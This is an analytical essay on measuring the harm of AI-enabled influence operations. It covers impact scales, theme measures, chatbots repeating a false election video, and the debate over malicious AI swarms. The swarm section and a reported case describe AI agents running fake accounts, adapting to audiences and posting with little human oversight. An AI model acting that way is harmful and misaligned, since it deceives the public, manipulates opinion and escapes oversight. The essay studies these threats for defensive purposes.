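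These payments make it easy to count the same harm twice. The state's money added nothing if the influencer would have posted the story for free, but the state is responsible for all of the resulting harm if the influencer would otherwise have posted about something unrelated. An analyst needs to estimate what the payment changed, and the posts alone don't show that.

Some operations don't fit clearly into either category. PBS's *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative* describes AI animations in the style of the "Lego" films. Mahsa Alimardani of the human-rights group WITNESS argued that the makers' skill and internet access pointed to ties with government offices. That reasoning may work in Iran, but an investigator couldn't treat good internet access as evidence of government ties in London, where it is common.

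*We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), by the research group Citizen Lab, describes an AI-enabled campaign against Iran's government that was partly synchronized with Israeli military strikes in June 2025. After considering alternatives, Citizen Lab judged that an Israeli government agency, or a closely supervised subcontractor, most likely ran the campaign. It seems to have had limited organic engagement, although some posts got tens of thousands of views.

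### Where the Breakout Scale fits badly

The Breakout Scale can't add up the reach of unrelated channels, so investigators could instead measure how far a claim spreads, regardless of who posts it. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the Breakout Scale with the organization's own Impact-Risk Index, which rates individual hoaxes. Investigators using an index like that would count 300 pages that repeat one story as a single large problem.

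Rating each claim separately would still miss different stories that support the same conclusion. False stories about a curfew and a tax on Christmas decorations both portray the British government as oppressive. The method that Warren and colleagues used for the theme of corruption would be better, since it measures a theme's share of the whole conversation. Investigators don't need to know who posted anything to use it, so it would work equally well for states, creators and crowds.

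Operations that build relationships need a different measure, as Anthropic pointed out in 2025. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that covers individual conversations between people and AI, how well an operation's accounts have integrated into a community, and information in the models.

The scale's categories don't cover chatbots, which are another way to reach an audience. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Investigators can't see how many people got a claim from a chatbot, though they can count the newspapers that repeat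 it.

### The dispute over AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues fear that these problems will become much worse. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals with varied content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could join many communities and stay for months, which is expensive to do with human operators.

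They present the harms as conditional. A swarm would be more effective on platforms that reward engagement and less effective if the public turned to verified news outlets. Platforms also have a commercial reason to act against fake accounts if they drive away real users.

Some of the predicted technology has since appeared. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of agents, running on Chinese open-weight models, to open fake accounts and post with little human involvement. Officials and researchers described the campaigns as crude. The report supports the prediction about automation but doesn't show that the agents adapted well or persuaded anyone. A small actor could download the same models, though running hundreds of accounts would still cost money.

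*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends separately measuring each property of a swarm, such as coordination or adaptation, on a scale. This would help, because people could otherwise argue indefinitely about whether a crude campaign counts as a swarm.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

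Skeptics can point to the null result from 2016 and to the low engagement recorded in most takedown reports. They can also argue that people's attention is limited, so a large amount of new propaganda mostly competes with existing propaganda. Exaggerating the threat can also do harm. Warren and colleagues quote a warning by Belogolova, Foster, Rid and Wilde that fixation on foreign disinformation may encourage a "conspiratorial outlook" in which people dismiss dissenters as mouthpieces of foreign spies.

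The skeptics have better evidence about past campaigns than about future ones. Low engagement among operations that AI companies caught early is weak evidence of how an agent that spends a year making friends in a hobby group would perform. But those who predict serious harm need to show that such an agent could keep its account, win trust and then change opinions.

An experiment by platforms could help answer DiResta's question. When a platform finds a covert network of AI accounts, it could hide the network's posts from a random half of the people who would otherwise see them, wait a week before removing the network, and survey both groups. If even a very large study found no difference between them in several such cases, those who fear swarms should lower their estimates of the risk. If it found changes in beliefs or voting intentions that lasted for months, skeptics should raise theirs.

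The platform would have to leave half of those people exposed for a week, which is hard to justify if the posts are dangerous. It would also have to randomize whole communities instead of individuals to account for what people hear from friends.

### What AI companies should test

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behavior. The ban is based on conduct, so it can apply to a ministry, a marketing firm or a lone activist. Both the ban and the platforms' takedown rules fit less well when a creator runs only one page.

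Schroeder and colleagues propose that leading AI companies also submit their models to standardized tests of persuasion. Such tests would help with operations that rely on conversation, but they measure only the last number in the formula. A model no more persuasive than its predecessor could still increase total harm by making it worthwhile for 10,000 more people to post.

A test for small actors would give beginners a fixed budget and a few days, and measure how much usable content they produce with and without the model. The results would be most informative about creators and lone operators, who have the fewest other resources.
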